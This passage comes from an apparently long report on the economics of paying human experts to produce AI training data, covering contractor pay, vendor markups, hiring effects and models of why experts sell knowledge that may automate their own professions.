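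Radiologists have fared much better than forecasters expected. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. In 2025, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients. An ageing population also needs more scans. There is no comparison group, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether demand would have grown faster without AI.

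Customer support agents appear among the declining young workers in the ADP data. The study of support agents described earlier did not cover hiring.

The effect on drivers is even harder to measure. Waymo has charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since 2023. Most ride-hailing drivers there are independent contractors, so payroll records don't include them. Drivers can also stay on the app but lose income because they wait longer between passengers, and even an accurate count of drivers could miss that loss.

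All these studies measure exposure to AI, but none measures how much training data workers in each occupation sold. Programmers were exposed partly because they had put billions of lines of code online for free. If AI did reduce hiring of young developers, paid demonstrations are only one of several possible causes.

### How much of the work can models do?

Tests of AI models on professional tasks suggest that the full effect on employment may not have appeared yet. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, people from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's result with a person's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, the best model matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

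A professional who writes a GDPval task has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files, which can be a large part of the job. Graders can prefer an answer that contains a serious mistake if the rest of it is better. A firm that wants to dismiss an analyst needs to know how often the model makes a costly error, and the share of comparisons it wins doesn't measure that. On Surge's stricter test of work with long documents, described earlier, even the best model failed most of the tasks.

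### When models can label for themselves

Simple labelling was among the first work lost to automation. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT and crowd workers classify the same tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. The researchers still needed trained assistants to produce the labels they measured accuracy against.

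Layoffs of annotators rarely have such a clear cause. Tesla dismissed about 200 people in California in June 2022, most of whom labelled video for its driver-assistance system. It had been developing software to label video automatically, but it was also cutting staff elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, laid off more than 500 people in September 2025, about a third of its annotation team. xAI said that it was replacing generalists with specialists and that it planned to hire many more specialists. Scale AI cut more than 200 staff after Meta's investment in the company led several of Meta's rivals to take their business elsewhere.

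An individual contractor's work can end within days. Carolina Perez Sands's work ended after about a week, when the model no longer needed her corrections, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). She has since taken a sales job. Katya's first project for Mercor, which had several hundred people on it, was paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Contractors in her position rarely find out whether a project ended because the model had learned enough or because the client changed its plans.

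Total demand has nevertheless grown. The annualized revenue of Handshake, a recruitment company that moved into training data, rose from $550 million at the start of 2026 to more than $1 billion in April. By July, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day. SOMO reports that data workers increasingly check chatbots after release, for example for false or harmful answers. It also cites a forecast that the sector's annual revenue will reach $10.2 billion by 2034. The latest revenue figures for Mercor, Handshake, Surge and Scale already add up to about half of that.

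*Human Resources Director* points out that vendors need models to improve, to prove that the data works, but also to stay flawed enough that clients come back. Vendors can meet both needs by moving on to harder tasks and new professions, but workers often can't make the same move. The generalists xAI dismissed, for example, could not have retrained as physicists in time for its next round of hiring.

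### What happens to wages if work itself produces the data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) examines where this process leads for workers in general, using a mathematical model of an economy made up of many tasks. Either workers or capital (here, machines and software) can do each task, and producers choose whichever is cheaper. In the model, every unit of a task produces data about that task, whether workers or capital do it, and the data never wears out.

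More data makes capital more productive at the task, with diminishing returns. Capital's productivity is f × D^η, where D is the amount of data, f measures how well machines learn from data about this task, and η lies between 0 and 1. In the researchers' numerical examples, η is 0.2, so doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%.

The other important number, σ, measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A hospital that lacks surgeons, for instance, can't solve the problem by hiring more accountants. If σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and the higher σ is, the more easily one task can replace another.

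The outcome depends on whether σ is greater than 1/η, which is 5 when η is 0.2:

- **Complements and weak substitutes (σ up to 1/η).** In the long run, capital does nearly everything. Wages rise at first, then level off.
- **Close substitutes (σ above 1/η).** If machines learn much faster from some tasks than from others, automation stops partway and wages grow without limit.

Economists usually expect tasks that complement machines to protect workers. If machines get better at reading scans and patients still need someone to explain the results, the explaining becomes more valuable. The same thing happens in the model, but only for a while. Because the economy needs the tasks that machines do badly, people do more of them, and this work produces the data eventually used to automate those tasks. Workers then crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down, while rising machine productivity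 pushes them up. In the long run, the two effects cancel out exactly.

When tasks are close substitutes for one another, capital flows to the tasks machines already do well. Data accumulates in those tasks, and the other tasks never produce enough data for machines to catch up. People keep doing the other tasks and share in the economy's growth.

The better outcome also requires that data about one task does not help with others. If each task's data helps with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows no matter how high σ is, and wages level off again. In Surge's training run, expert tasks from some fields improved a model's work in others, which is a small piece of evidence that such spillovers exist.

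Automation may still take a long time to finish. Without spillovers or growth in the amount of capital, the share of tasks left to workers eventually shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1−η). If η is 0.2, the elapsed time must grow sixteenfold for that share to halve. But in one of the simulations, this slowdown starts only after capital has taken over about 95% of tasks.

Farboodi and colleagues include expert contractors only in an extension of their model, to solve what they call a "cold start" problem. Machines can't do some tasks until they have a minimum amount of data, so companies pay lawyers or doctors to produce it. Once the machines can do a task, ordinary use supplies the rest of the data. This would make paid training temporary for any given task, even if new tasks keep the vendors busy for years.

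The model has no unemployment, and all its workers are equally productive, so it covers wages in general but not whether a translator can become a nurse. Farboodi and colleagues also pick values of σ and η for illustration rather than estimating them, so their results don't show which of the two outcomes to expect.

### Could experts gain instead?

Automation can also make experts more valuable by doing their routine work. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the effect depends on which tasks an occupation loses. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and wages rise. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining job, so employment grows while wages stagnate or fall.

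Spell-checkers took over the simplest part of proofreading. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US proofreaders fell by 60%, while their hourly wages rose by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. Satellite navigation took over knowing the streets, one of the hardest parts of driving a taxi. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by 249%, compared with 49% in other occupations, but their wages rose by only 16%. Ride-hailing apps also made it much easier to become a driver, so navigation can't explain all of these changes. The wage figures for proofreaders also exclude those who had to find another occupation.

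Occupations that require more expertise tend to pay more. Autor and Thompson measure expertise by how rare the words in an occupation's task descriptions are, since specialists tend to have their own vocabulary. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had wages about 36% higher, up from about 17% in 1980.

So far, AI seems to have removed easier tasks first in many offices. This would explain why employment has fallen among young workers but not among their older colleagues. Senior staff may even gain for now, if they can get drafts from a model in minutes instead of from a junior in days. But data vendors focus especially on the difficult parts of a job, because they want tasks that current models fail. If that data works as intended, automation will shift from removing the easier tasks, as it did for proofreaders, towards removing the harder ones,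 as it did for taxi drivers. The customer support assistant may be an early sign of this shift, since it helped newcomers most.

New tasks could also make up for some of the losses, and training AI is one of them. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each per day. This work is Chris's only income, and rushed projects are followed by months without work, so it has replaced some of his lost pay but not his former career.

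In Autor and Thompson's theoretical model, automation raises an expert's wage until machines can do the expert part of the job. The wage then drops as less skilled workers enter the occupation. Radiologists or senior programmers who are highly paid today could therefore have a secure future or see their pay fall suddenly.

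## How the pay is set

In 2026, vendors advertised pay of $10 to $400 an hour for training AI models. Actual earnings are harder to estimate, because many contractors spend unpaid hours waiting for tasks and can lose a project without notice.

### Advertised rates

In January 2026, Mercor's listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026). Mercor said its average was $86. In July, one Mercor listing offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour, and another offered junior investment analysts about $105 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week, InvestmentNews reported. By October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400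 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Rates for a single profession also differ widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from public job boards and calculates a median for each platform. These were the lowest and highest medians in early December 2026:

| Field | Lowest | Highest | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake) | 15 |
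| Law | $20 (RWS) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

Part of the gap comes from platforms hiring in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same category of work. Few people could quadruple their pay by switching platforms, though, because the categories are broad. "Finance and accounting", for example, could cover both a bookkeeper and a fund manager.

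Pay in low-wage countries is less well documented. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Those figures come from one project several years ago that required no professional credential, so they are a poor guide to what a Kenyan doctor or programmer could earn from training models today.

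### What contractors earn

The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. For someone with the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce real pay to less than $12 an hour. The sample is small, and workers with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey.

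Unpaid training and meetings can reduce the rate much further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes two workers on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, who tried to count all their hours. One, in Portugal, calculated that they earned about $4 an hour, and the other, in the US, less than $5. But Nieman Lab interviewed a journalism graduate who was working nearly full-time on Outlier for about $35 an hour and had recommended it to classmates.

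Experts' earnings vary even more. *你可能會是下個目標* (2026), a repost of Dzieza's full report in English, mentions a playwright making $10,000 a month. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. In Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recounts getting and losing work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

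Mercor pays contractors $4 million a day, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also reports. That averages about $133 for each of 30,000 contractors, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. The table compares this with earlier figures, including some from Contrary Research's company profile.

| Date | Paid per day | Per contractor per day | Weekly hours at the average rate | Source |
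|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | $50 | 4 | Contrary Research |
| January 2026 | $2 million | $67 | 5 | Angelo |
| July 2026 | $4 million | $133 | 11 | The Star |

The calculation assumes that Mercor pays these sums seven days a week, that 30,000 people share them, and that the average rate has stayed at about $86 since January. The number of people is the weakest assumption, because Mercor has given 30,000 as the number of contractors it manages, the number it hired during 2025 and the number who work in a given week. If more people now share the money, the average contractor's earnings have grown less than the table implies.

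The average rate is also uncertain, because Mercor has not said whether it gives more weight to contractors who work longer hours. Thousands of contractors have worked for $21 an hour or less. If the average paid hour earned $40, the July figure would mean 23 hours of work a week instead of 11.

At $86 an hour, $28 million a week pays for about 326,000 hours, enough for 8,100 full-time workers or about 11 hours a week for each of the 30,000 contractors. The actual split is somewhere between these extremes, since Angelo reports that some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. The totals are consistent with the many accounts of irregular work, but they don't show how many contractors want only a few hours at the weekend, as a surgeon might, and how many want a full-time job and can't get one, as a screenwriter might.

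### Cuts and rises

The best-documented pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor then offered contractors a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who joined Nova said the tasks were the same. In its email, Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours, but contractors would have had to work 52.5 hours at $16 to earn as much as they had in 40 hours at $21. Mercor said the information was inaccurate but didn't say which details were wrong.

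The new rate was below California's minimum wage, then $16.50. According to Dzieza, a supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states where the minimum was higher than the project's rate, but that people in those states who were already on the project could continue. Mercor treats its workers as independent contractors, to whom minimum wage laws generally don't apply.

Katya, the former content marketer, earned $8 an hour less when she moved to a project nearly identical to her first, and the tasks were harder. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. According to people in the industry, this happens because a developer orders a batch of data, tests its effect on the model and then asks for something slightly different. The new tasks take longer, but the vendor has already quoted a price.

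Suppose a vendor charges $540 for a task and pays a contractor $100 an hour to do it. If the vendor expects the task to take four hours, it expects to keep $140. If new instructions add an hour, it keeps $40. To get back to $140, it must either cut the hourly rate to $80 or make contractors finish in four hours.

The evidence that pay has risen is weaker. Mercor's total payments more than doubled between October 2025 and July 2026, but its stated average rate rose only from $85 in October 2025 to $86 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put the average at $95 in September 2025. Civil rights attorneys were offered $400 in October 2026, but this doesn't show that pay has risen since January, because the top listing then was for a different profession. Some buyers have shifted their spending towards expensive specialists, as xAI did when it dismissed its generalists. This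 can raise the average even if nobody is paid more for the same work.

### What moves the rate

A contractor's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they will accept a job, depends mostly on their other options. A lawyer with plenty of clients has little reason to write rubrics for $50 an hour, while someone without work may accept much less. Cullen and colleagues have measured reservation wages in an experiment. Of four journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed, two earned more from training AI than from journalism, and the other two said freelance journalism usually paid better.

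AI can lower this minimum. Lindsay, a graphic designer in Dzieza's report, lost 85% of her work within a year and blamed image generators. She then accepted work from Mercor at $21 an hour. If models reduce what designers can earn elsewhere, developers can pay them less for the knowledge used to train the next model.

A scarce credential raises the rate as long as developers need what its holder knows. Few people can spot a mistake in a condensed matter calculation, and those who can usually have other well-paid work. But the need can disappear quickly, even when the credential is still scarce. Dzieza describes a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had worked steadily for a year writing rubrics for questions that models got wrong. By late 2025, models had become better at linguistics, and he could barely find one such question a week. The project ended, and he had been out of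 work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him.

Cheap screening increases the number of workers competing for the same projects. US employers spent an average of about $4,700 per hire in 2023, according to Contrary Research. Mercor uses an AI interviewer, and candidates can reuse a successful assessment when they apply for similar roles. Interviewing another thousand people therefore costs the company little, and keeping them waiting costs it almost nothing. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. With so many approved candidates, a vendor can cut a rate, lose some of its contractors and still finish the project.

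Contractors can't easily use a good record at one vendor to ask another for more money, because confidentiality agreements stop them from describing their past projects in any detail. Matthew McMullen, a strategy executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence is "like their pricing power", referring to the labs.

A contractor who works ten unpaid hours for every twenty paid at $60 an hour effectively earns $40 an hour, but a newcomer can't know this ratio before accepting an offer. Vendors also reduce the time they will pay for. In one case, the target for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Someone who still needs five hours but records only three and a half earns 70% of the advertised rate. Some of Dzieza's interviewees under-reported their hours in this way because they feared losing the project if they went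 over the target.

Training data has few large buyers. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to documents seen by The Information (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). Dzieza counts about half a dozen developers that buy this data in bulk. They can play vendors off against one another, and vendors can pass the pressure on to contractors. However, vendors also compete for workers, and new ones often start by offering better terms than the established platforms. Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training went from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to The Information. Vendors growing that fast may have to offer higher pay to specialists who have other options.

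### How much the vendor keeps

Mercor reportedly charged clients about 35% more than it paid its contractors in February 2024, according to Contrary Research. At that markup, a client would pay about $115 for a contractor whose rate is $85, and Mercor would keep the other $30 to cover recruitment, management and profit.

More recent figures point to a similar markup. Mercor passed $2 billion in annualized revenue in June 2026, or about $5.5 million a day. Its revenue includes what it pays contractors, as Foody explained in TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. If contractors receive $4 million of the daily $5.5 million, Mercor keeps about 27% of what clients pay, a markup of 37% on contractors' pay.

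This estimate is rough because both numbers are rounded and were growing quickly. A similar calculation doesn't work for October 2025, because the reported annualized revenue of $450 million was less than a year of payments at $1.5 million a day. The revenue figure was probably out of date.

Other intermediaries have kept much more. Under the Kenyan contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the price also covered buildings, benefits and management. Extra layers of contractors can lower pay too. In 2025, WIRED reported that some specialist raters working on Google's products earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic employed them directly, but $18 to $22 if they came through another contractor.

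### Why the rate follows time and not the model's value

A lawyer who spends ten hours on a project at $400 an hour earns $4,000, whether the model serves a hundred people or a hundred million. Economists call data nonrival because one use of it leaves just as much for the next. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that labour is different, because a lawyer writing rubrics can't advise a client in the same hour. The contractor therefore gives up other work for each hour spent on the project, while the developer's gains can grow with every copy of the model and every later model trained on the same data.

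In a simple model of bargaining, the contractor's pay is r + b(v − r), where r is the least the contractor will accept, v is the most the developer would pay this particular contractor, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the contractor's bargaining power. Even if the AI system is worth billions of dollars, v is only what the developer would lose if this contractor refused.

The developer loses very little when one lawyer refuses a task that another can do. Suppose a contractor won't work for less than $80 an hour and a replacement would cost the developer $90, including recruitment. Then v, the most the developer would pay this contractor, is $90, and the price falls between $80 and $90 however much revenue the model brings in. If every suitable lawyer refused together, the developer could lose the whole improvement their data would have brought, so v would be far higher for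 the group.

Finished data is also hard to sell because a buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and can copy it once they have. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Developers can avoid it by paying people to produce new data to order, as they do through Mercor. They usually pay an hourly rate plus the vendor's charge, and the contractor signs over the rights before starting.

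If only one employee knows how a company's systems work, that person is much harder to replace, so the employer would lose more if they refused to explain the systems. In principle, the employee should be paid more for explaining them. But the employer already pays for the employee's time, and according to InvestmentNews, MIT economist Danielle Li argues that workers typically receive nothing extra when their expertise is used to train a model.

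### Hours, tasks, items and licences

When work takes longer than planned, a buyer paying an hourly rate pays for the extra time, unless the contractor works off the clock. If the buyer pays a flat fee per task, the contractor works the extra time unpaid, and may earn nothing for the task if the vendor pays only for work that passes review. Amanda Brown, a biology professor who worked through Mercor and Handshake, told the New York Times that pay had shifted from hourly rates to flat fees, for tasks that took far longer than expected. Some payment schemes also reward accuracy to discourage rushing.

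Material that already exists usually has a price per item or a licence fee. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected examples:

| Way of pricing | Example | Price | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By item | HarperCollins books, for Microsoft | $5,000 per title | Author and publisher, half each |
| By item | Unpublished video, for OpenAI and Meta | $1 to $4 per minute | The video's creator |
| By licence | Reddit posts, for Google | About $60 million a year | Reddit |
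| By licence | News Corp articles, for OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | News Corp |

Developers get some data without paying for it. People who use a free chatbot, for example, may let its developer train on their conversations. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also point out that free public datasets hold prices down, since few buyers will pay much for data similar to what they can download.

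Their list of 24 major deals marks eight as paying the people who created the data, nine as paying them nothing, and seven as partial, variable, unclear or not applicable. This supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that only seven deals paid creators and the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries. One of the eight paying deals is a legal settlement over pirated books. The list also includes Salesforce's purchase of a software company, which isn't a sale of training data in the usual sense. It covers only deals that became public, so nobody knows how common payment is in the rest of the market.

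The list marks the Mercor deal as one that pays creators. Expert contractors get money for their data, unlike most people whose posts or articles a platform has licensed. But they normally get nothing more when the developer reuses a rubric they have already been paid for.

### Well paid or underpriced?

One contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* expects never to earn as much again. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that many people who produce data will be underpaid if companies can make them undercut one another. Both could be right, because the contractor is comparing the pay with other jobs, while the argument that workers are underpaid depends on how much more companies might pay if workers had more bargaining power.

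Judging by the advertised rates, the work probably pays well for specialists with steady projects, but probably not for generalists on $15 or $16 an hour. For most experts, there is no figure for average hourly earnings over a year that counts all the time the work took, including interviews, waiting and unrecorded overtime. Comparing that figure with what they could have earned elsewhere would show whether they are well paid. Vendors already have the payment records and much of the tracked time, but they would have to ask contractors about the remaining hours.

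Vendors' margins alone can't explain severe underpricing. If Mercor kept nothing, an average rate of $86 would rise to about $118. If experts' data is worth several times what they receive, most of the difference must go to developers or their customers.

To measure that difference, a developer could train one version of a model with a profession's data and another without it, then compare the profits from each. Nobody has published such a comparison. The developer would have to put a price on improvements like the one in Surge's training run, where 865 expert tasks helped to nearly double the share of test tasks a model passed. If each task took five hours at $86 an hour, the experts earned about $370,000 in total. They were underpaid as a group if the improvement earned a developer $100 million, but probably not if it earned $500,000. Even at $100 million, a single expert could not have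 demanded much more, because the model would have improved almost as much without that person's tasks.

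## Why experts sell even when their profession loses

A vendor can easily replace anyone who turns a project down, so a financial adviser who refuses loses the fee and is just as exposed to automation as before. Each adviser therefore has a reason to sell, even if all of them would be better off if nobody did.

### When a sale pays

An expert who cares only about their own income should sell if

pay − cost of time > q × L

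where q is the chance that this one sale decides whether the model works, and L is the income the expert loses if it does.

Suppose there are 1,000 advisers, and a developer needs data from any 50 of them to build a model that can do their job. If the model works, every adviser loses $200,000 in future income, including those who refused to help. A project pays $5,000 for time worth $3,000, so a seller gains $2,000. That is 1% of $200,000, so an adviser gains by selling whenever q, the chance that their refusal would stop the model from being built, is below 1%.

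An adviser's sale determines whether the model works only if exactly 49 other advisers sell, because the model needs data from at least 50. An adviser who thinks every number of other sellers from 0 to 999 is equally likely should put q at 0.1%. The expected loss from selling is then $200, a tenth of the gain.

The developer pays $250,000 for fifty sales, and the profession loses $200 million. Each seller gains $2,000 and then loses $200,000. The advisers could all promise to refuse, but anyone who broke the promise alone would still be $2,000 better off.

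Refusing makes sense for an adviser who expects total sales to be very close to 50. If each of the others independently has a 5% chance of selling, the probability of exactly 49 sales is nearly 6%, and the expected loss is more than $11,000. If each has a 10% chance, the probability of exactly 49 sales falls below one in a hundred million. Few contractors could tell which situation they are in, because developers rarely reveal how much data they need and confidentiality agreements hide who has already sold.

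### Deals that harm people outside them

Economists studied this problem long before anyone sold training data. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist with 100 customers and a possible rival that must serve at least 15 of them to cover its costs. The monopolist asks customers to sign a promise never to buy from the rival. If 86 sign, only 14 are left, so the rival stays away and everyone pays the monopoly price. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the monopolist may get the signatures for almost nothing.

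A monopolist only has to compensate customers who could block its plan by refusing. This answered an old objection to the idea that such contracts could be harmful, which was that customers lose more from a monopoly price than the monopolist gains, so it could never afford to compensate them all. Similarly, a data buyer doesn't have to pay advisers for their lost careers if none of them could save those careers by refusing.

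Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, generalizes the argument to one buyer or seller who deals separately with many people. Each deal can have an externality, a gain or loss for people outside it. If deals harm those who stay out, too many deals tend to be made, because each one makes refusing less attractive for everyone else. Segal's examples include citizens who sell their votes to someone with a bad policy, and workers who promise an employer not to join a union that would have raised everyone's pay.

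"Too many" means more than would be best for the buyer and all the sellers combined. If the model in the example were worth $300 million to the developer, the developer could in principle compensate every adviser and still profit, so the sales would not be excessive in Segal's sense. The sales would be excessive if the model were worth only $50 million. Segal's measure leaves out people outside the contracts, such as clients who would get cheaper advice.

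Approaching advisers one at a time can help the developer further. Suppose the model is worth $1 million to the developer, 49 of the 50 advisers it needs have sold, and only two are left. The last one could block the model and would want at least $203,000 to cover the lost income and the time, which the developer would pay. The adviser who gets the first offer knows that refusing would only pass the sale to the last adviser, so anything above the $3,000 that covers their time is worth accepting. The same reasoning applies backwards through a long queue, so a developer that could make take-it-or-leave-it offers to all 1,000 advisers in turn could get its 50 sales for little more than the cost of their time.

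Rasmusen and colleagues made a similar argument about customers, and Segal and Whinston (2000) corrected the conditions under which it holds. In a reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the improvements and stressed that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. The argument also requires people to reason many steps ahead, but vendors don't need contractors to do so. A contractor who knows nothing about the queue can still assume that someone else will take the project.

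Experts have a harder time refusing as a group than the customers in the older work. A customer who signs gives up the chance to buy from the rival, so if everyone else refuses, refusing is best for that customer too. But an adviser who sells data while everyone else refuses still gains $2,000. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), a laboratory study of the customers' problem, found that letting buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. Talking would probably help data sellers less, because each would still be tempted to break a promise not to sell. They would need a way to enforce such promises, such as selling only as a group.

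Second, models usually improve gradually, not suddenly at the fiftieth contribution. If the harm grew in equal steps over 50 contributions, each sale would cost the seller $4,000 in future income, twice what it earned them. An adviser should then refuse if the vendor could never replace their contribution, but refusing prevents no harm if another adviser can supply the work. Spreading the same harm over 500 contributions would reduce the cost of each sale to $400. Segal shows more generally that when effects are gradual, one person's influence shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

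### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their mathematical model, the knowledge available to machines grows through ordinary research and through software that records experts at work. The growth from recording equals the time experts spend on judgements nobody has yet reduced to a measurement, multiplied by a "capture rate", the efficiency with which the software records what they do. Catalini and colleagues call this second process the Codifier's Curse. An expert earns a premium for handling unusual cases, but each recorded solution makes the next such case less unusual for a machine.

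Experts as a group would gain by withholding their knowledge. But few of them know something that nobody else knows, so if one refuses to sell, a competitor will. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting, although all would do better if they all cooperated. They also argue that when a skill will soon lose its value, experts have a reason to sell it while there is still demand.

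The curse also affects experts who never work for a vendor. A lawyer who corrects an AI assistant's draft at work, or a scientist who publishes a result, adds to the same stock of knowledge. An expert who refuses to sell therefore withholds only part of what they know.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that the automation of experts is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their model supports. They assume that experts cannot coordinate and that the buyer can find a replacement. They don't estimate the capture rate, which may be low for work that leaves few records.

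In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) divides difficult work into tasks that are similar across companies and tasks that depend on one company's clients, systems and history. In this model, an AI supplier learns the common tasks from everyone, at a speed that no single company affects. One company's senior staff are "a rounding error" compared with all the material the supplier has.

That is an assumption of the model, not a result, though it seems reasonable for most common tasks. Under this assumption, the simulation shows the junior share of a company's workforce rising from 58% to 66% by 2035 even if the company records nothing from its senior staff, because juniors with AI take over work that used to need a senior. If the company does record its seniors' judgement, the share reaches 75%. The number of seniors halves by 2051 without recording and by 2037 with it. So if every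 senior at one company withheld what they knew, they would slow the change there but not prevent it. Seniors matter more for tasks specific to the company, which the AI can learn only from them.

Many individually harmless choices can together shrink a source of data. Catrinescu points to Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions and an important source of training data for early models. It received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots existed and sped up after ChatGPT came out. Programmers switched to asking models because it was easier, without intending to deprive the models of data.

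### The reasons contractors give

Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024, reviews AI-written news articles for Mercor. "I didn't invent AI and I'm not going to uninvent it," he told the Wall Street Journal. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* quotes this and also reports Valdes-Dapena's view that AI would carry on if he stopped, which amounts to setting q at zero in the example.

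Many others need the money. Ruth Fowler reluctantly took the work to pay her rent as television jobs became scarce, according to Longreads. Katya answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour because she was desperate, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Unemployment lowers the pay a person will accept, and someone whose career has already collapsed also has less future income to protect.

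Some contractors doubt that the model will replace them. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who works for Mercor, told the Journal that the job had taught her AI's limitations. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) argues that seeing those limitations helps programmers and engineers work out where they still fit. If so, training a model gives workers some benefit beyond the fee and reduces their expected loss from automation.

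These explanations fit the theory well, but they come from reporters' interviews with people who had already sold. An article about Mercor's contractors would not include someone who refused. People may also decide to take the money first and conclude afterwards that selling made no difference. Still, the Communications Workers of America's survey of data workers showed that some people do the work even though they believe they will be replaced.

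### When refusing can make a difference

An expert whom nobody can replace always decides whether the work gets automated, so in the example that person would want at least $203,000 instead of $5,000. The economist Danielle Li, quoted by MIT News, says experienced workers are paid for the rarity of their skill and that AI lets the skill exist outside them. A rare specialist should therefore charge for the income they will lose by selling, and a buyer who needs the data may well pay. But the specialist has no reason to charge for anybody else's loss. If one person's knowledge were enough to automate the work of 1,000 people, that person might be paid $203,000, but the other 999 would still lose nearly $200 million in total.

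Members of a small profession may also have some power. Suppose there are only 60 advisers and the developer still needs 50. Even if each of the others is 90% likely to sell, the chance that exactly 49 of them sell is 3.6%. The expected loss from selling is then $7,200, so the developer would have to pay more than $10,200 per project. That is twice the original price, but the total of about $510,000 is still small compared with the profession's loss of $12 million. A small group can also monitor its members more easily, and 11 refusals would block the model.

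Professional norms discourage every sale, whether or not they prevent it. In the original example, an adviser would refuse if they cared more about colleagues' disapproval than about $2,000. Journalists have expressed such disapproval. Fourth Estate Weekly's *Journalists Are Training AI to Replace Editorial Staff* likens the work to digging one's own grave. According to the full headline of Fowler's essay, *I Work in Hollywood*, people who used to make television are "secretly" training AI, which suggests that they expect to be judged but sell anyway. A headline and an opinion newsletter are weak evidence, but secrecy would make any such norm less effective, and vendors' confidentiality agreements make secrecy easy.

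Concern for colleagues could have a larger effect. An adviser who puts q at 0.1% expects the sale to cost the profession $200,000 (0.1% of $200 million). Someone who cared about other advisers' losses even 1% as much as their own would refuse. But refusing helps colleagues only if it leaves the developer short of data, which it doesn't when the vendor has a replacement ready.

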